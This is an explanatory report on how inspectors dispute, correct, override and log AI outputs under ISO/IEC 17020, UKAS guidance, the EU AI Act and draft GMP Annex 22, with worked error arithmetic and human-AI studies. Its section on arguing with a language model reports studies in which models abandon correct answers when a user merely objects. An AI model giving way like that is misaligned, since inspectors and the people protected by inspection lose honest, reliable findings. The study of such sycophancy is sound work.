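# How inspectors challenge, override and log AI outputs in regulated inspection

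## Inspection, AI outputs and the ways to dispute them

Inspection is the examination of a product, process or place to find out whether it meets stated requirements. A weld inspector looks for cracks, a food inspector for vermin, and a security officer for weapons in a suitcase. Instruments help, but much of the work depends on professional judgement. For example, it often takes experience to tell whether a mark on a pipe is a harmless scratch or the start of a crack. Inspection is regulated when a law or an official scheme sets the requirements, restricts who may inspect, and attaches consequences to the result, such as keeping a failed boiler out of use or a failed batch of medicine out of pharmacies.

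AI systems now propose some inspection findings. An AI output is a finding, score, classification or draft text that an AI system gives an inspector. A challenge is any recorded act of disputing an AI output, by the inspector or by someone the result affects. The act must be recorded because an inspector who distrusts a result and works around it without recording the disagreement leaves nothing for anyone else to examine.

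### Who takes part

The inspector examines the product, plant or premises of a person or firm, called the inspected party. The inspection body is the organisation that carries out the inspection and is responsible for its result. It may be a private company, a department inside a factory or a government office.

The inspected party is not always the one who asked for the inspection. An insurer, for instance, may order the inspection of a boiler that a factory owns. ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, calls whoever requests the inspection the client. The 2026 edition added this definition, according to NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a clause-by-clause comparison with the 2012 edition by Australia's national accreditation body. Under the standard, the inspection body reports its results to the client, so the factory, which has the most reason to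 dispute a finding, may hear of it second-hand.

Inspection bodies also differ in how independent they are of what they inspect. Under the standard, a "type A" body is independent of everyone involved and has no part in designing, making, selling, owning or maintaining the items it inspects or competing ones. Every other body is "type non-A" and must keep inspection separate from its other work. A manufacturer's own inspection department, for example, inspects the firm's own goods, so the firm loses money when its inspectors reject sound ones.

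The AI supplier, which builds or trains the model, may be the inspection body itself or an outside firm that has never seen the items being inspected. Buying a model does not transfer responsibility from the inspection body. According to NATA's summary of the standard, the legal entity behind an inspection body is responsible for all its inspection activities, and the body remains responsible for the result and any verdict on conformity even when it subcontracts the whole inspection.

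Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, NATA in Australia and DAkkS in Germany, check inspection bodies against standards for competence and impartiality. Their main sanction is to withdraw accreditation. A regulator enforces the law and can close a plant or stop a sale. One office may fill two of these roles. For example, a city health department that inspects restaurants is both regulator and inspection body, so an owner who disputes its findings does so with the same authority that can close the restaurant.

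### Where AI enters an inspection

An AI output can come before anyone has inspected the item. For example, a model ranks restaurants by their likely violations and inspectors visit those at the top of the list, or a program reads a machine's sensor data and flags the machine to be opened up. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) include a similar example, a system that detects wear in safety-related parts and so a need for maintenance. Such outputs predict where problems are and direct people to some places and not others. They are awkward to dispute because a restaurant at the bottom of the list has no reason to complain, and nobody visits to learn whether its kitchen was clean. Statisticians call this gap selective labels, meaning that outcomes are known only for items that an earlier decision led someone to examine.

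The more familiar kind of AI examines the item itself. It takes a photograph, X-ray or ultrasonic scan and produces a flag, a mark that the item may be defective, often with a defect class such as "crack" and a boundary around the suspect area. Some systems only sort items. PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a draft text on AI in medicines manufacture from an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, gives the example of a model that sorts products into "accept" and "reject". It also suggests that the manufacturer consider having the model return "undecided" when its confidence is very low.

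In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that a European drug manufacturer built to handle deviations, the incidents in which production departs from procedure. The tool read the description of an incident, asked the person reporting it a few questions, then proposed a risk class and drafted the corrective plan. The quality team approved every classification, and each looked reasonable. Bhandari and the client found the problem only after they sorted several months of results by site and saw that one site never had a deviation rated above "medium". The model had learned from a plant that made sterile products, while this site did packaging. When a report lacked words such as "sterile", the model scored the incident low, though some of those incidents deserved a high rating.

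This is one consultant's account of one unnamed client, and it gives no counts, so it can't show how common such errors are. Still, it is clear enough why the reviewers missed them. They approved outputs one at a time, so they could dispute an output only if it looked wrong on its own, and none did.

### A worked example: 10,000 items

A hypothetical batch of 10,000 items, 100 of them defective, can help show which outputs are worth disputing. The AI catches 90% of the defective items (its sensitivity) and passes 95% of the sound ones (its specificity).

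| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| AI passes | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The AI flags 495 sound items as defective (false calls) and passes 10 defective items (misses).

Both percentages sound respectable, and yet most flags are wrong. The chance that a flagged item really has a defect is

0.90 × 0.01 ÷ (0.90 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 ÷ 0.0585 ≈ 0.154,

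or about 15%. The cause is the rarity of defects. Five per cent of a very large number of sound items outweighs 90% of a small number of bad ones. An inspector who dismissed every flag without looking would be right 85% of the time, and would also release 90 defective items.

The same model's flags are correct more often in a worse batch. If 1,000 of 10,000 items were defective, it would flag 900 defective items and 450 sound ones, so two-thirds of its flags would be correct. Inspectors at a careless supplier and at a careful one could therefore form opposite opinions of the same tool, even though both groups had read their own experience correctly.

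Summary scores can hide all this. The AI's accuracy, the share of all items it sorts correctly, is just under 95%, but a rule that passed everything would score 99%. The AI's precision, the share of flags that are right, is the 15% above, and its F1 score, which combines precision with sensitivity, is about 26%. PIC/S names all of these as possible test measures for an accept-or-reject model and lets the manufacturer choose among them, so that choice can greatly affect how well the model appears to perform.

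The inspected party has no motive to dispute a pass, so someone has to look for misses. They make up 10 of the 9,415 passed items, roughly one in 940. An auditor who drew 500 passed items at random and examined them without error would still have about a 58% chance of finding no misses.

The table also depends on knowing the ground truth, which is the best available determination of an item's real condition, for example from laboratory testing. Real inspections seldom have it. For a weld, getting it may mean cutting the weld open, and until someone does, describing a result as a "false call" is one party's opinion.

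### Query, correction, override, complaint, appeal

People dispute AI outputs in several ways and often confuse the terms for them. These ways differ in who acts and what changes as a result.

| Form of challenge | Who acts | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Query | Usually the inspector | Nothing yet; the output waits for a check |
| Correction | An inspector or other qualified reviewer | The content of the output, such as the defect class |
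| Override | A person with authority over the case | The AI output no longer counts in this case |
| Complaint | Anyone with a grievance, staff included | Possibly the inspection body's practice |
| Appeal | Usually the inspected party | Possibly the inspection decision |

Suppose one of the 585 flags concerns a weld that the AI has labelled as cracked. The inspector thinks the dark line may be a shadow and makes a query by asking for a second image before anyone uses the result. The new image shows gas pores in the metal and no crack, so the inspector makes a correction by replacing the AI output with a new label. The weld may still be rejected because of the pores. If the pores are small enough to be within tolerance and an authorised person releases the weld despite the AI's flag, that person has made an override.

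Suppose instead that the inspector agrees with the flag and rejects the weld. The fabricator can appeal, which means formally asking people who did not make the decision to reconsider it. The appeal is against the inspection body's decision. By then the inspector has adopted the AI output as a finding, and the fabricator may not know that an AI was involved.

A fabricator who notices that the camera seems to flag every weld finished by grinding can complain about the camera without contesting any particular rejection. In *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment* (2025), the British accreditation body UKAS advised that clients should have an accessible way to complain about AI outputs they believe to be incorrect. It classed these challenges as complaints, along with those that an organisation's own staff raise through whistleblowing. The 2026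 edition of ISO/IEC 17020 has separate clauses and procedures for complaints and appeals, so a fabricator's letter about an AI output may be handled differently depending on whether it disputes the tool or the rejection.

None of these acts changes the AI. Many inspection models are static, meaning their parameters do not change during use, so they will repeat a false call however often an inspector overrides it. Inspectors' corrections change the model only if someone collects them, judges which were right and uses those to retrain it.

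### The rules that apply, and how firmly

No single instrument governs AI in inspection. The main ones differ in whom they cover and in how hard they bind.

**ISO/IEC 17020:2026** covers all inspection bodies. It is a standard, not a law, and it binds bodies that seek accreditation or whose contracts or regulator require compliance. Clause 6.2.9 now lists artificial intelligence, along with augmented reality and remote inspection, among the technologies a body may use. According to NATA, the clause requires the body to ensure that the technology suits its use, that procedures protect data integrity and security, and that hardware and software stay in working order. Clause 7.2.5 requires inspection methods to address activities in which the inspector's judgement may rely on technology, as well as results that come from AI.

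These duties are broad, and NATA's summary doesn't specify how an inspector should overrule an AI output or what error rate is tolerable. An inspection body could buy the tool in the worked example and argue that it is "suitable and adequate", and the accreditation body's assessor would have to judge that claim on the facts. NATA issued its guide in August 2026, with effect from October, so there is little experience with the new edition.

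**The UKAS bulletins** give advice on how existing standards apply to AI. They are for all the conformity assessment bodies that UKAS accredits, including testing laboratories, certifiers and inspection bodies. The June 2025 bulletin is the more direct about disputes. One of its five principles is "contestability and redress", under which users and affected third parties should be able to challenge AI-driven decisions that may cause harm or bring material risk. UKAS also asked bodies to manage the risk of over-reliance on AI outputs. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking.

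The second bulletin, UKAS's *Understanding AI in accredited conformity assessment* (March 2026), introduced a companion text that UKAS wrote jointly with DAkkS. It repeated that neither text adds requirements for accreditation. An inspected party therefore cannot rely on the contestability principle alone and has to find support in the underlying standard, such as the clauses on appeals. An accredited body must, however, tell its accreditation body when it adopts AI, because this counts as a significant change, which it already had to report. The notice has to cover what the system does, what data or knowledge went into it, where the body uses it, and how far the body relies on it, from administrative help through decision support to automated decisions.

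**The EU AI Act**, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is binding law. Its strictest duties, including human oversight and logging, apply to "high-risk" systems. Being used for inspection does not by itself make a tool high-risk. A system can qualify as high-risk in two ways.

Under the product route, a system must meet two conditions. It must be a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU safety laws listed in the Act's Annex I, which include those on lifts, pressure equipment and medical devices. That product must also need a third-party conformity assessment. In its draft guidelines, the European Commission counted detecting a need for inspection as a safety function where neglect could lead to physical harm. Quality control unrelated to safety does not count. A tool with no safety purpose can still qualify if its failure would endanger people or property, and the Commission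 counted false negatives and false positives as possible failures.

Software in a lift that monitors wear in a safety-critical part and calls for an inspector would probably be a safety component, but a camera that checks the paint in the lift factory would not. A factory camera that checks welds on pressure vessels before sale is harder to classify. A defect it misses could be lethal, but the Commission described a safety component as something that is, or is meant to be, part of the regulated product, and the camera never becomes part of the vessel. On that wording, the camera seems to fall outside the product route unless it is itself a regulated product. None of the Commission's examples for this route settles the question.

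The other way an AI system can be classed as high-risk is through the list of uses in Annex III, which covers areas such as critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) pointed out that not every AI system in these areas is high-risk.

None of the high-risk duties applies yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems under Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to systems covered by the product laws in Annex I. The law firm added that the amendment narrows what counts as a safety component. Systems that only assist users or optimise performance no longer count automatically, provided that their failure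 creates no risk to health or safety. The amendment also removes machinery from the products directly subject to the full set of high-risk rules, and separate legislation will set its AI rules. The European Commission published its draft guidelines on 19 May, before these changes took effect, so its guidance on machinery in particular may need revision.

**Draft Annex 22** would join the EU's guidelines on good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules for controlling the production of medicines. It covers AI in "critical" uses, those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. The guidelines interpret EU legislation, which imposes the binding duties, as IntuitionLabs (2026) noted in a guide for the industry. In practice, a manufacturer would still have to answer to GMP inspectors who work from the guidelines.

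The draft is much more specific than the other instruments. PIC/S would allow only static models that return the same output whenever they receive the same input, and would keep generative AI, including large language models, out of critical uses. A model must perform at least as well as the process it replaces. If human inspectors on a line catch 93% of defects, the 90% in the worked example would be too low, and a manufacturer that has never measured its inspectors' performance cannot know whether a model meets the requirement. Any change to a model in operation would go through change control, which means the change is assessed, tested and approved, with documentation, before it enters use. A manufacturer may test a model less thoroughly if a person makes the final decision, but must then monitor that person's performance as it would any other manual process and keep records of the reviews,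 which may have to cover every output.

Parts of the draft annex may be dropped. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), whose inspectors' working group drafted the annex with PIC/S, consulted on it from July to October 2025. In February, EMA (2026) reported about 1,300 comments and expected to publish a final document by the end of the year. The agency then held a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026 about the models that the draft excludes. In *Multistakeholder workshop on expert contributions to artificial intelligence guidance development*, EMA said that the consultation had suggested support for allowing generative AI, and that it was still weighing the implications. It asked experts how much human oversight a system with technical guardrails would still need, and whether some critical decisions should be off limits to such systems whatever the safeguards. Six weeks after the workshop, Drapeau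 (2026) judged in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that the ban might be dropped.

The annex had not been adopted by 4 November 2026, when Pharmaceutical Online still described it as a consultation draft. According to *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years*, the inspectors aim in their work plan to give the European Commission a final text by the end of 2026. The Commission would then still have to adopt it.

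## How an inspector flags, questions and overrules an output

Most of the rules above leave the inspection body to decide how to handle a dispute. In a hypothetical case, a camera on a production line photographs a vial of injectable medicine. The AI flags the vial, draws a box around a dark speck and classifies it as a "particle" with a confidence of 0.71. The inspector on duty thinks the speck is an air bubble.

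### One disputed vial, step by step

The inspector first needs evidence that the AI did not have. Swirling the vial helps distinguish a bubble, which rises, from a particle, which usually sinks or drifts. Looking at the same photograph again mostly repeats the model's work.

*Language-in-the-Loop Culvert Inspection on the Erie Canal* (Turkar, Dighe and Dantu, 2025) describes a field test in which a four-legged robot went through a 66-metre drainage culvert. A language model that reads images marked suspect areas with a box, a confidence score and a written reason. Canal staff agreed with 61.4% of these first proposals, and with 80% of the assessments made after the robot had moved in and taken close-ups. The test covered only one culvert, and nobody cut into the wall to check whether the staff and the model were right, but it suggests that some disputes come from poor images.

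If swirling the vial doesn't resolve the doubt, the inspector enters a query, and the vial has to be held where someone can find it. This hold is easy to leave out of a design. A line that drops every flagged vial into one reject bin has already carried out the AI's decision, and the vial may be among several hundred others by the time anyone reads the query. The problem is worse when the inspector doubts a pass, because the vial may already be on its way to packaging. Holding vials takes up space and causes delay, so a firm with a delivery deadline will be tempted to release the batch before answering the query.

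The inspector then enters a correction, "air bubble, no defect", and an authorised person decides whether to accept it. That person needs to see the original output, the correction and the evidence for each, because they can't check the inspector's judgement from the correction alone. If they agree, the decision overrides the flag and the vial rejoins the batch. Otherwise the vial stays rejected, and the correction stays on file beside the decision. In a small firm the inspector and the authorised person may be the same person, in which case this step adds a record but no second opinion.

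Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues (2025), in *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling*, proposed a screen for reviewing AI outputs after two years of workshops and interviews with industry, including car, aerospace and coatings firms. It puts the image in the middle, shows the predicted label with its uncertainty, and lets the inspector correct the label, annotate the image and add notes. A separate timeline marks when people overrode the AI, so a supervisor could notice, for example, that overrides cluster after a lamp change. The team had not yet built or tested the design.

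Inspectors cannot go through all these steps for every item. At 30 seconds each, examining the 585 flags in the earlier worked example would take just under five hours, and examining all 10,000 items would take about 83 hours. Wiggerthale and Reich (2025), in *Human in the Loop Visual Inspection for Safety Critical Systems*, considered it impractical for a person to decide every case when thousands of images arrive each day. In their design for steel surfaces, an expert sees the images on which a model is uncertain or models disagree.

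### Who looks first

An inspector can judge the item before or after seeing the AI output. The usual worry about showing the output first is that people will drift towards it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in medicine, compared pathologists' numerical estimates before and after AI advice. It reports that they moved, on average, about half the distance from their own figure to the AI's, whether the advice made their estimate better or worse. The AI's figure seemed to influence them more when they were short of time.

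Asking people for their own judgement before showing them the AI's creates the opposite problem, because they often keep their answer even when the AI is right. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, analysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets, on tasks from diagnosing skin cancer to spotting fake videos. None came from industrial inspection. When the AI contradicted a person's initial judgement, people adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right and rejected it in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

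The first situation arose in about 21 of every 100 cases and the second in about 13. Per 100 cases, people corrected about seven errors by following the advice and introduced two or three new ones, so they made fewer errors overall. They also rejected advice that would have corrected about 14 more.

These two results may conflict less than they seem to. An expert estimating a quantity can move half-way towards the AI's figure, but an inspector who must accept or reject a vial has no middle option. Inspection includes both kinds of judgement, such as measuring a crack and deciding whether the weld passes. The same display order could therefore lead an inspector to move a measurement towards the AI's figure but stick with an initial pass-or-fail decision on the same form. Berger and colleagues got better results by sending disagreements to an independent second person, but this took extra staff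 time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

If an inspection body wants an inspector's first judgement to be uninfluenced by the AI, it has to keep the inspector from seeing the AI's output beforehand. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) describes a protocol for accountants in which the screen hides the language model's panel until the professional has recorded a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence from 0 to 100. The paper leaves open whether this reduces harmful reliance or hardens people's own first mistakes.

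A hidden panel also fails if the inspector receives only flagged items, because receiving an item reveals the AI's opinion. Mixing the 585 flagged items with an equal number of passed items would restore some doubt and give the inspector a chance to find items the AI wrongly passed, but it would also double the five hours of work.

How display order affects reading time is uncertain even in radiology, where researchers have studied it for years. Singh, Gunda and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, pooled studies of lung scans. Reading took 77.5 seconds longer per case when AI marks appeared after the radiologist's own look, and 11.4 seconds less when they appeared alongside it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the interval around the second ran from about eight minutes saved to eight minutes lost. In *Assessing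 workflow impact and clinical utility of AI-assisted brain aneurysm detection*, AI assistance significantly lengthened the median reading time, from 107 to 122 seconds for a junior radiologist and from 89 to 103 for a senior one. Because the study had only one reader at each level, it shows little more than that AI can't be assumed to save time.

### What the inspector enters

A single "reject" button is the quickest way to record disagreement. One click is enough for a false call, such as a defect flagged on a sound vial, because there is no defect to classify or outline. In other cases, a click is ambiguous. An inspector who rejects the flag "crack" on a weld might mean that the weld is sound, that the marks are pores, or that the crack is two centimetres to the left.

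Inspectors can avoid most of the extra work if the screen first has them mark whether there is any defect, and requires a class and boundary only if there is. In the worked example, 495 of the 585 flags would end at that first step. If a full correction took 40 seconds, correcting all 90 of the others would take an hour. Some of those corrections would be careless, since an inspector tired of drawing outlines may let a nearly right box stand.

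When the AI misses something, there is no flag to reject, so inspectors can record the miss only if the screen lets them add a mark. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a medical study, the second readers could validate an annotation, dismiss it or add a new one.

Many systems also prompt the inspector to record why they disagreed. Fixed reason codes take seconds to enter and are easy to count, but people under pressure tend to pick the first one on the list, or "other". Free text takes longer and someone has to read it, but it can capture a cause that nobody foresaw, such as condensation on the lens every Monday morning. A short list with an optional note is a reasonable compromise if the list separates "AI output wrong" from "output right, item within tolerance". When an authorised person releases a weld with small, permitted pores, the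 AI may have described the pores correctly. If both cases shared a single code, the supplier would count that release as an AI error.

Requiring a reason only for overrides makes it easier for inspectors to agree with the AI. At 15 seconds per reason, an inspector who correctly dismisses the 495 false calls spends about two hours explaining, while a colleague who accepts every flag spends none. Requiring reasons for accepted flags too would remove this advantage and add only about 23 minutes, because so few flags are correct. Requiring a reason for each of the 9,415 passes would add 39 hours, so inspectors could be expected to explain a sample of them at most.

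Giving reasons for accepting an output can also become a formality. In Bhandari's account, the quality team at the drug manufacturer approved every risk class the AI proposed, and could truthfully have typed "looks reasonable" each time. A more useful entry names something the inspector checked, such as "swirled, speck sank". Draft Annex 22 does not specify whether its records of human review must include reasons.

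### When the model returns "undecided"

A model doesn't have to classify every item. In section 9.2 of draft Annex 22, PIC/S provides for an "undecided" result when confidence is very low, and calls for a threshold so that a model classifies only when it is suitable to do so. PIC/S gives no figure for the threshold, but it expects the system, where applicable, to log a confidence score for every result during testing, which the manufacturer can use to set one.

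Suppose the model estimates the probability that a vial is defective, and the manufacturer requires at least 0.80 confidence to accept or reject it. A vial at 0.93 gets "reject", and one at 0.06 gets "accept" because the model is 94% confident that it is sound. The disputed vial, at 0.71, gets "undecided" and goes to a person without a verdict.

Applied to the batch of 10,000, such a threshold might give these invented but plausible results:

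| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags | 78 | 195 | 273 |
| AI passes | 4 | 9,123 | 9,127 |
| Undecided | 18 | 582 | 600 |

The model now misses four defective items instead of ten, and 29% of its flags are right instead of 15%. But people have to examine 873 items instead of 585, which adds 2.4 hours at 30 seconds each. The benefit also depends on how well they examine them. Only 3% of the undecided items are defective, so inspectors will get used to passing them. If they wrongly pass six of the 18 defective ones, ten defective items leave the factory, as many as the model missed before. Reviewing undecided items can't catch the other four, because the model was confident about them.

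It may be wise to hide the AI's leaning on these items. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, 76 of which it got wrong. Seeing the AI's top two answers made people much more accurate where the AI was right but did not meaningfully help where it was wrong. On this subset, people who saw the AI's answers adopted incorrect ones more often than not. The questions were not inspection tasks, but a screen that reads "undecided, probably defective" would encourage the same mistake.

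A single confidence score is also a crude measure of uncertainty. Wiggerthale and Reich ran each steel image through a model several times with parts of the network randomly switched off, and treated wide variation between runs as a sign of uncertainty. They reported that this check, combined with visual explanations and a check for disagreement between models, identified every wrong prediction in their demonstration. The result is impressive, but it comes from one dataset and might not hold in another factory. A medicines manufacturer would also have to reconcile the randomness with the draft annex's requirement for repeatable outputs, perhaps by fixing the random settings in advance.

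According to the minutes of a June meeting, EMA (2026) planned to publish the annex in early 2027.

### What Article 14(4) lets an overseer do

For high-risk systems in the EU, the ability to overrule an output will be a legal requirement. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as amended in July 2026. The AI's provider must supply the system in such a way that the people assigned to oversee it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

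- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor its operation, so that they can detect and deal with anomalies (a);
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output (b);
- interpret the output correctly (c);
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output (d);
- intervene in its operation or stop it in a safe state (e).

Article 14 does not separately define the verbs in point (d), but the vial example suggests a natural reading. An inspector disregards the output by judging the vial as if the AI had produced nothing, and overrides it by releasing the vial despite the flag. Reversing an output means undoing something it has already caused, such as the vial's move to the reject bin, which is possible only if someone can still identify the vial. A factory that wants to be able to reverse outputs therefore needs some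 form of hold, although Article 14 does not mention one.

A similar problem arises when an inspector halts a sorting line, because the vials already past the camera but not yet sorted have no result. In a safe state, the system would presumably treat them as uninspected. If it accepted them by default, stopping the line would release unchecked medicine.

Under paragraph 5, when a high-risk system identifies people remotely from biometric data, nobody may act on the identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control. Article 14 has no such requirement for welds or vials, so one person can override an output. It also does not require the overseer to give a reason. Its powers belong only to the overseer, so a fabricator who objects to a rejected weld cannot use point (d) to reverse it.

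### Arguing with a language model

A static image classifier normally gives the same photograph the same score, even if an inspector objects. A conversational system, which answers typed questions with a language model, can change its answer because the objection becomes part of the text from which the model generates its next response. Suppose an inspector asks whether a deviation report describes a major fault, gets "no", and replies that this looks wrong. The model may well switch to "yes" because of the objection, so the switch isn't reliable confirmation that the fault is major.

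Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, tested how much such a switch is worth. Lee had four small open models answer multiple-choice questions and replied to every answer, right or wrong, with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", so the objection carried no information about whether the answer was correct. One model, Qwen3-4B, had initially answered 66% of a set of general exam questions correctly. Given up to 1,024 tokens (word fragments) to respond to the objection, it abandoned 13.6% of its correct answers and corrected 43.2% of its wrong ones. Limited to 96 tokens, it abandoned 8.4% and corrected 12.3%.

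Excluding switches from one wrong answer to another, these rates mean that about 62% of changes corrected a wrong answer when replies were long, but only about 43% did when replies were short. The rest replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

Lee put the overall effect into a formula. If a is the model's initial accuracy, c the share of wrong answers it repairs and k the share of right answers it abandons, the change in accuracy is

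(1 − a)c − ak.

Objecting raises accuracy only while a is below c ÷ (c + k), which is 76% for Qwen3-4B with long replies. With the same two rates, a model that started at 95% accuracy, about the figure in the worked example, would lose nearly 11 percentage points if inspectors questioned every output. But the rates depend on the task. On school science questions, Qwen3-4B abandoned only 3.6% of its right answers and corrected 49.6% of its wrong ones. At those rates, a model that started at 95% would lose about one percentage point.

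*Not One Belief* (2026) reports worse results than Lee's, finding that objections without content turned correct answers into wrong ones and failed to correct wrong ones. Reply length and the choice of model may each explain part of the difference.

Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, found that large commercial models also differ. They replayed conversations with 11 of them about 760,000 times and compared each objection with a control that omitted it. In one test, six models had to follow a short program and judge whether a number passed a threshold, so every answer was either right or wrong. When a user mildly disputed the answer, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. It often redid the calculation in writing, and under most of the polite objections, 85% to 94% of the replies that did so ended with the correct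 answer. Anthropic's smaller Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers 16.5 points more often than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite view fairly confidently. It made most of its changes without any visible calculation.

In this test, a reversal by Sonnet 4.6 was a good sign that its first answer had been wrong, while a reversal by Haiku 4.5 was, if anything, a slight sign that its first answer had been right. An inspector who sees only the reversal can't tell which situation applies, so the reversal doesn't show that the objection was correct.

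A model's firmness under challenge is no better a guide to whether its answer is right. Huang and Zhang planted a written calculation with one corrupted step as Sonnet 4.6's first answer. When a user disputed it, the model gave up the wrong answer less often than when the researchers had planted only the wrong value. Their follow-up checks showed that this effect depends on the conditions, but inspectors should still be wary when a model gives a long justification and keeps its answer after an objection.

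Separating doubt from evidence helps an inspector question an output. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes a model that drops a correct answer when the user adds no new information from one that corrects a wrong answer after receiving relevant evidence. An inspector can therefore give the system the new photograph or measurement without mentioning a preferred answer. Evidence from a user can also be false. In *Seeing Through the Forgery Is Not Enough* (2026), users disagreed with medical image models and attached a fabricated document. A model could reject the document in its reply and still drop its correct finding later.

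The safest procedure is to treat the model's first answer as the AI output and the inspector's objection as a query, then settle the query by examining the item. The model's later answers can point to something to check, but the authorised person should not count them as a second opinion.

### What happened at Purolea without a review

In all the cases so far, someone at least looked at the output. But the US Food and Drug Administration's warning letter *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (April 2026) describes a small Michigan manufacturer where, the agency found, nobody had properly reviewed what the AI wrote. The letter followed a three-day inspection in October 2025. The company, whose homeopathic products included remedies for shingles and genital herpes, had told investigators that it used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and master production or control records. The AI played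 no part in detecting defects.

FDA cited the failure to review these documents as a violation of its manufacturing rules. It also said the firm had distributed drugs without process validation, which shows that a production process reliably gives the intended result. When investigators pointed this out, the owner said she had not known it was legally required because the AI agent "never told" her.

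The firm had several problems besides its use of AI. Investigators found insects and filth in the building, and the company had released products without testing them for microbes. Its quality unit had also failed to ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The letter therefore can't show how much harm the AI did, or that a firm with a working quality unit would have made the same mistake. Purolea had stopped production by the time FDA sent the letter. If it resumes and uses AI for this work, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any output or recommendation.

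Reviewing an AI output takes time, and shortcuts can weaken the review. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared ways of checking AI-generated answers against a source document. People with an automated aid that supplied supporting information were faster than people who had only the full document, but those whose aid came from a language model also accepted more of the answers and trusted the AI more.

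Even a reviewer who read every AI-written page carefully would have struggled to notice Purolea's missing validation, because there was no sentence to query or correct. To find such an omission, the reviewer has to start from the regulations and check that the firm has done what each one requires.

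## Whether overrides make inspection more accurate

Purolea's mistake was to check nothing. But checking brings errors of its own, because an inspector who overrules an AI output is sometimes wrong.

### The arithmetic of an override

Suppose an AI makes accept-or-reject decisions and is right in a share a of cases. An inspector overrules a share w of its wrong outputs and a share f of its right ones. With only two possible answers, overruling a wrong output always gives the right one, and overruling a right output always creates an error. The final share of correct decisions is therefore

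a(1 − f) + (1 − a)w.

The first term counts right outputs that the inspector left alone, and the second counts wrong outputs that the inspector fixed. Without any overrides the share would be a, so overrides raise accuracy only if

(1 − a)w > af.

Lee's formula for objecting to a language model has the same structure, with the model's second answer in place of the inspector's.

The more accurate the AI, the harder it is for an inspector to pass this test. The model in the worked example gets 9,495 of 10,000 items right and 505 wrong. An inspector who wrongly overrules 1% of the right outputs adds about 95 errors, and must fix 95 of the 505 wrong outputs, or 19%, to keep accuracy from falling. At this accuracy, lowering f by one percentage point improves accuracy as much as raising w by 19 points. Telling inspectors to be more sceptical may well raise both, and if each rose by one point, accuracy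 would fall by 0.9 points.

The formula weights all errors equally, which inspection bodies rarely do. Suppose an inspector reviews only the 585 flags, correctly overrules 440 of the 495 false calls, and wrongly dismisses 9 of the 90 real defects. Accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, but the number of defective items leaving the factory rises from 10 to 19. These overrides are worthwhile only if releasing a defective item is less than about 49 times as bad as scrapping a sound one (440 ÷ 9). That may be the case for a scratched phone case but not for an injectable medicine.

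A high w can also be misleading. Only 10 of this model's 505 wrong outputs are misses, so an inspector could overrule 98% of the wrong outputs without catching any missed defects.

### Circuit boards at Siemens

The most direct evidence from factory inspection comes from Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*. In summer 2021 they ran an experiment at a Siemens factory in Zug, Switzerland, with 48 workers who averaged nearly 14 years' experience. Each worker judged the same 200 photographs of printed circuit boards, 28 of them defective, with about ten seconds for each. That made 9,600 assessments.

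An AI gave every board a quality score from 0 to 100. The researchers told the workers that a score below 90 suggested a defect and that the AI could make mistakes, but not how often it did. They randomly assigned workers to see either the score alone or the score with a heatmap, an overlay that marks where the AI detected a possible defect. Both groups saw the same scores, so any systematic difference between the groups should be due to the heatmaps.

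Workers with heatmaps overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong outputs, against 86.4% for workers with only the score. They also followed 98.6% of its right outputs, against 93.5%. If the AI were right 95% of the time, the formula would give a final accuracy of about 98.5% with heatmaps and 93.1% with only the score. Workers with only the score would therefore lower accuracy from the AI's 95%, even though they would catch most of its mistakes.

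The AI at Siemens was in fact better than that. It detected 92.9% of the defects, and its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on defective and on sound boards, was 95.6%. With 28 defective boards and 172 sound ones, those figures mean it got 26 and 169 right respectively, or 97.5% overall. The same conversion of each group's average rates gives these approximate errors per 200 boards:

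| | Defective boards passed | Sound boards rejected | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Workers with score only | 5 | 8 | 13 |
| Workers with score and heatmap | 2 | 1 | 3 |

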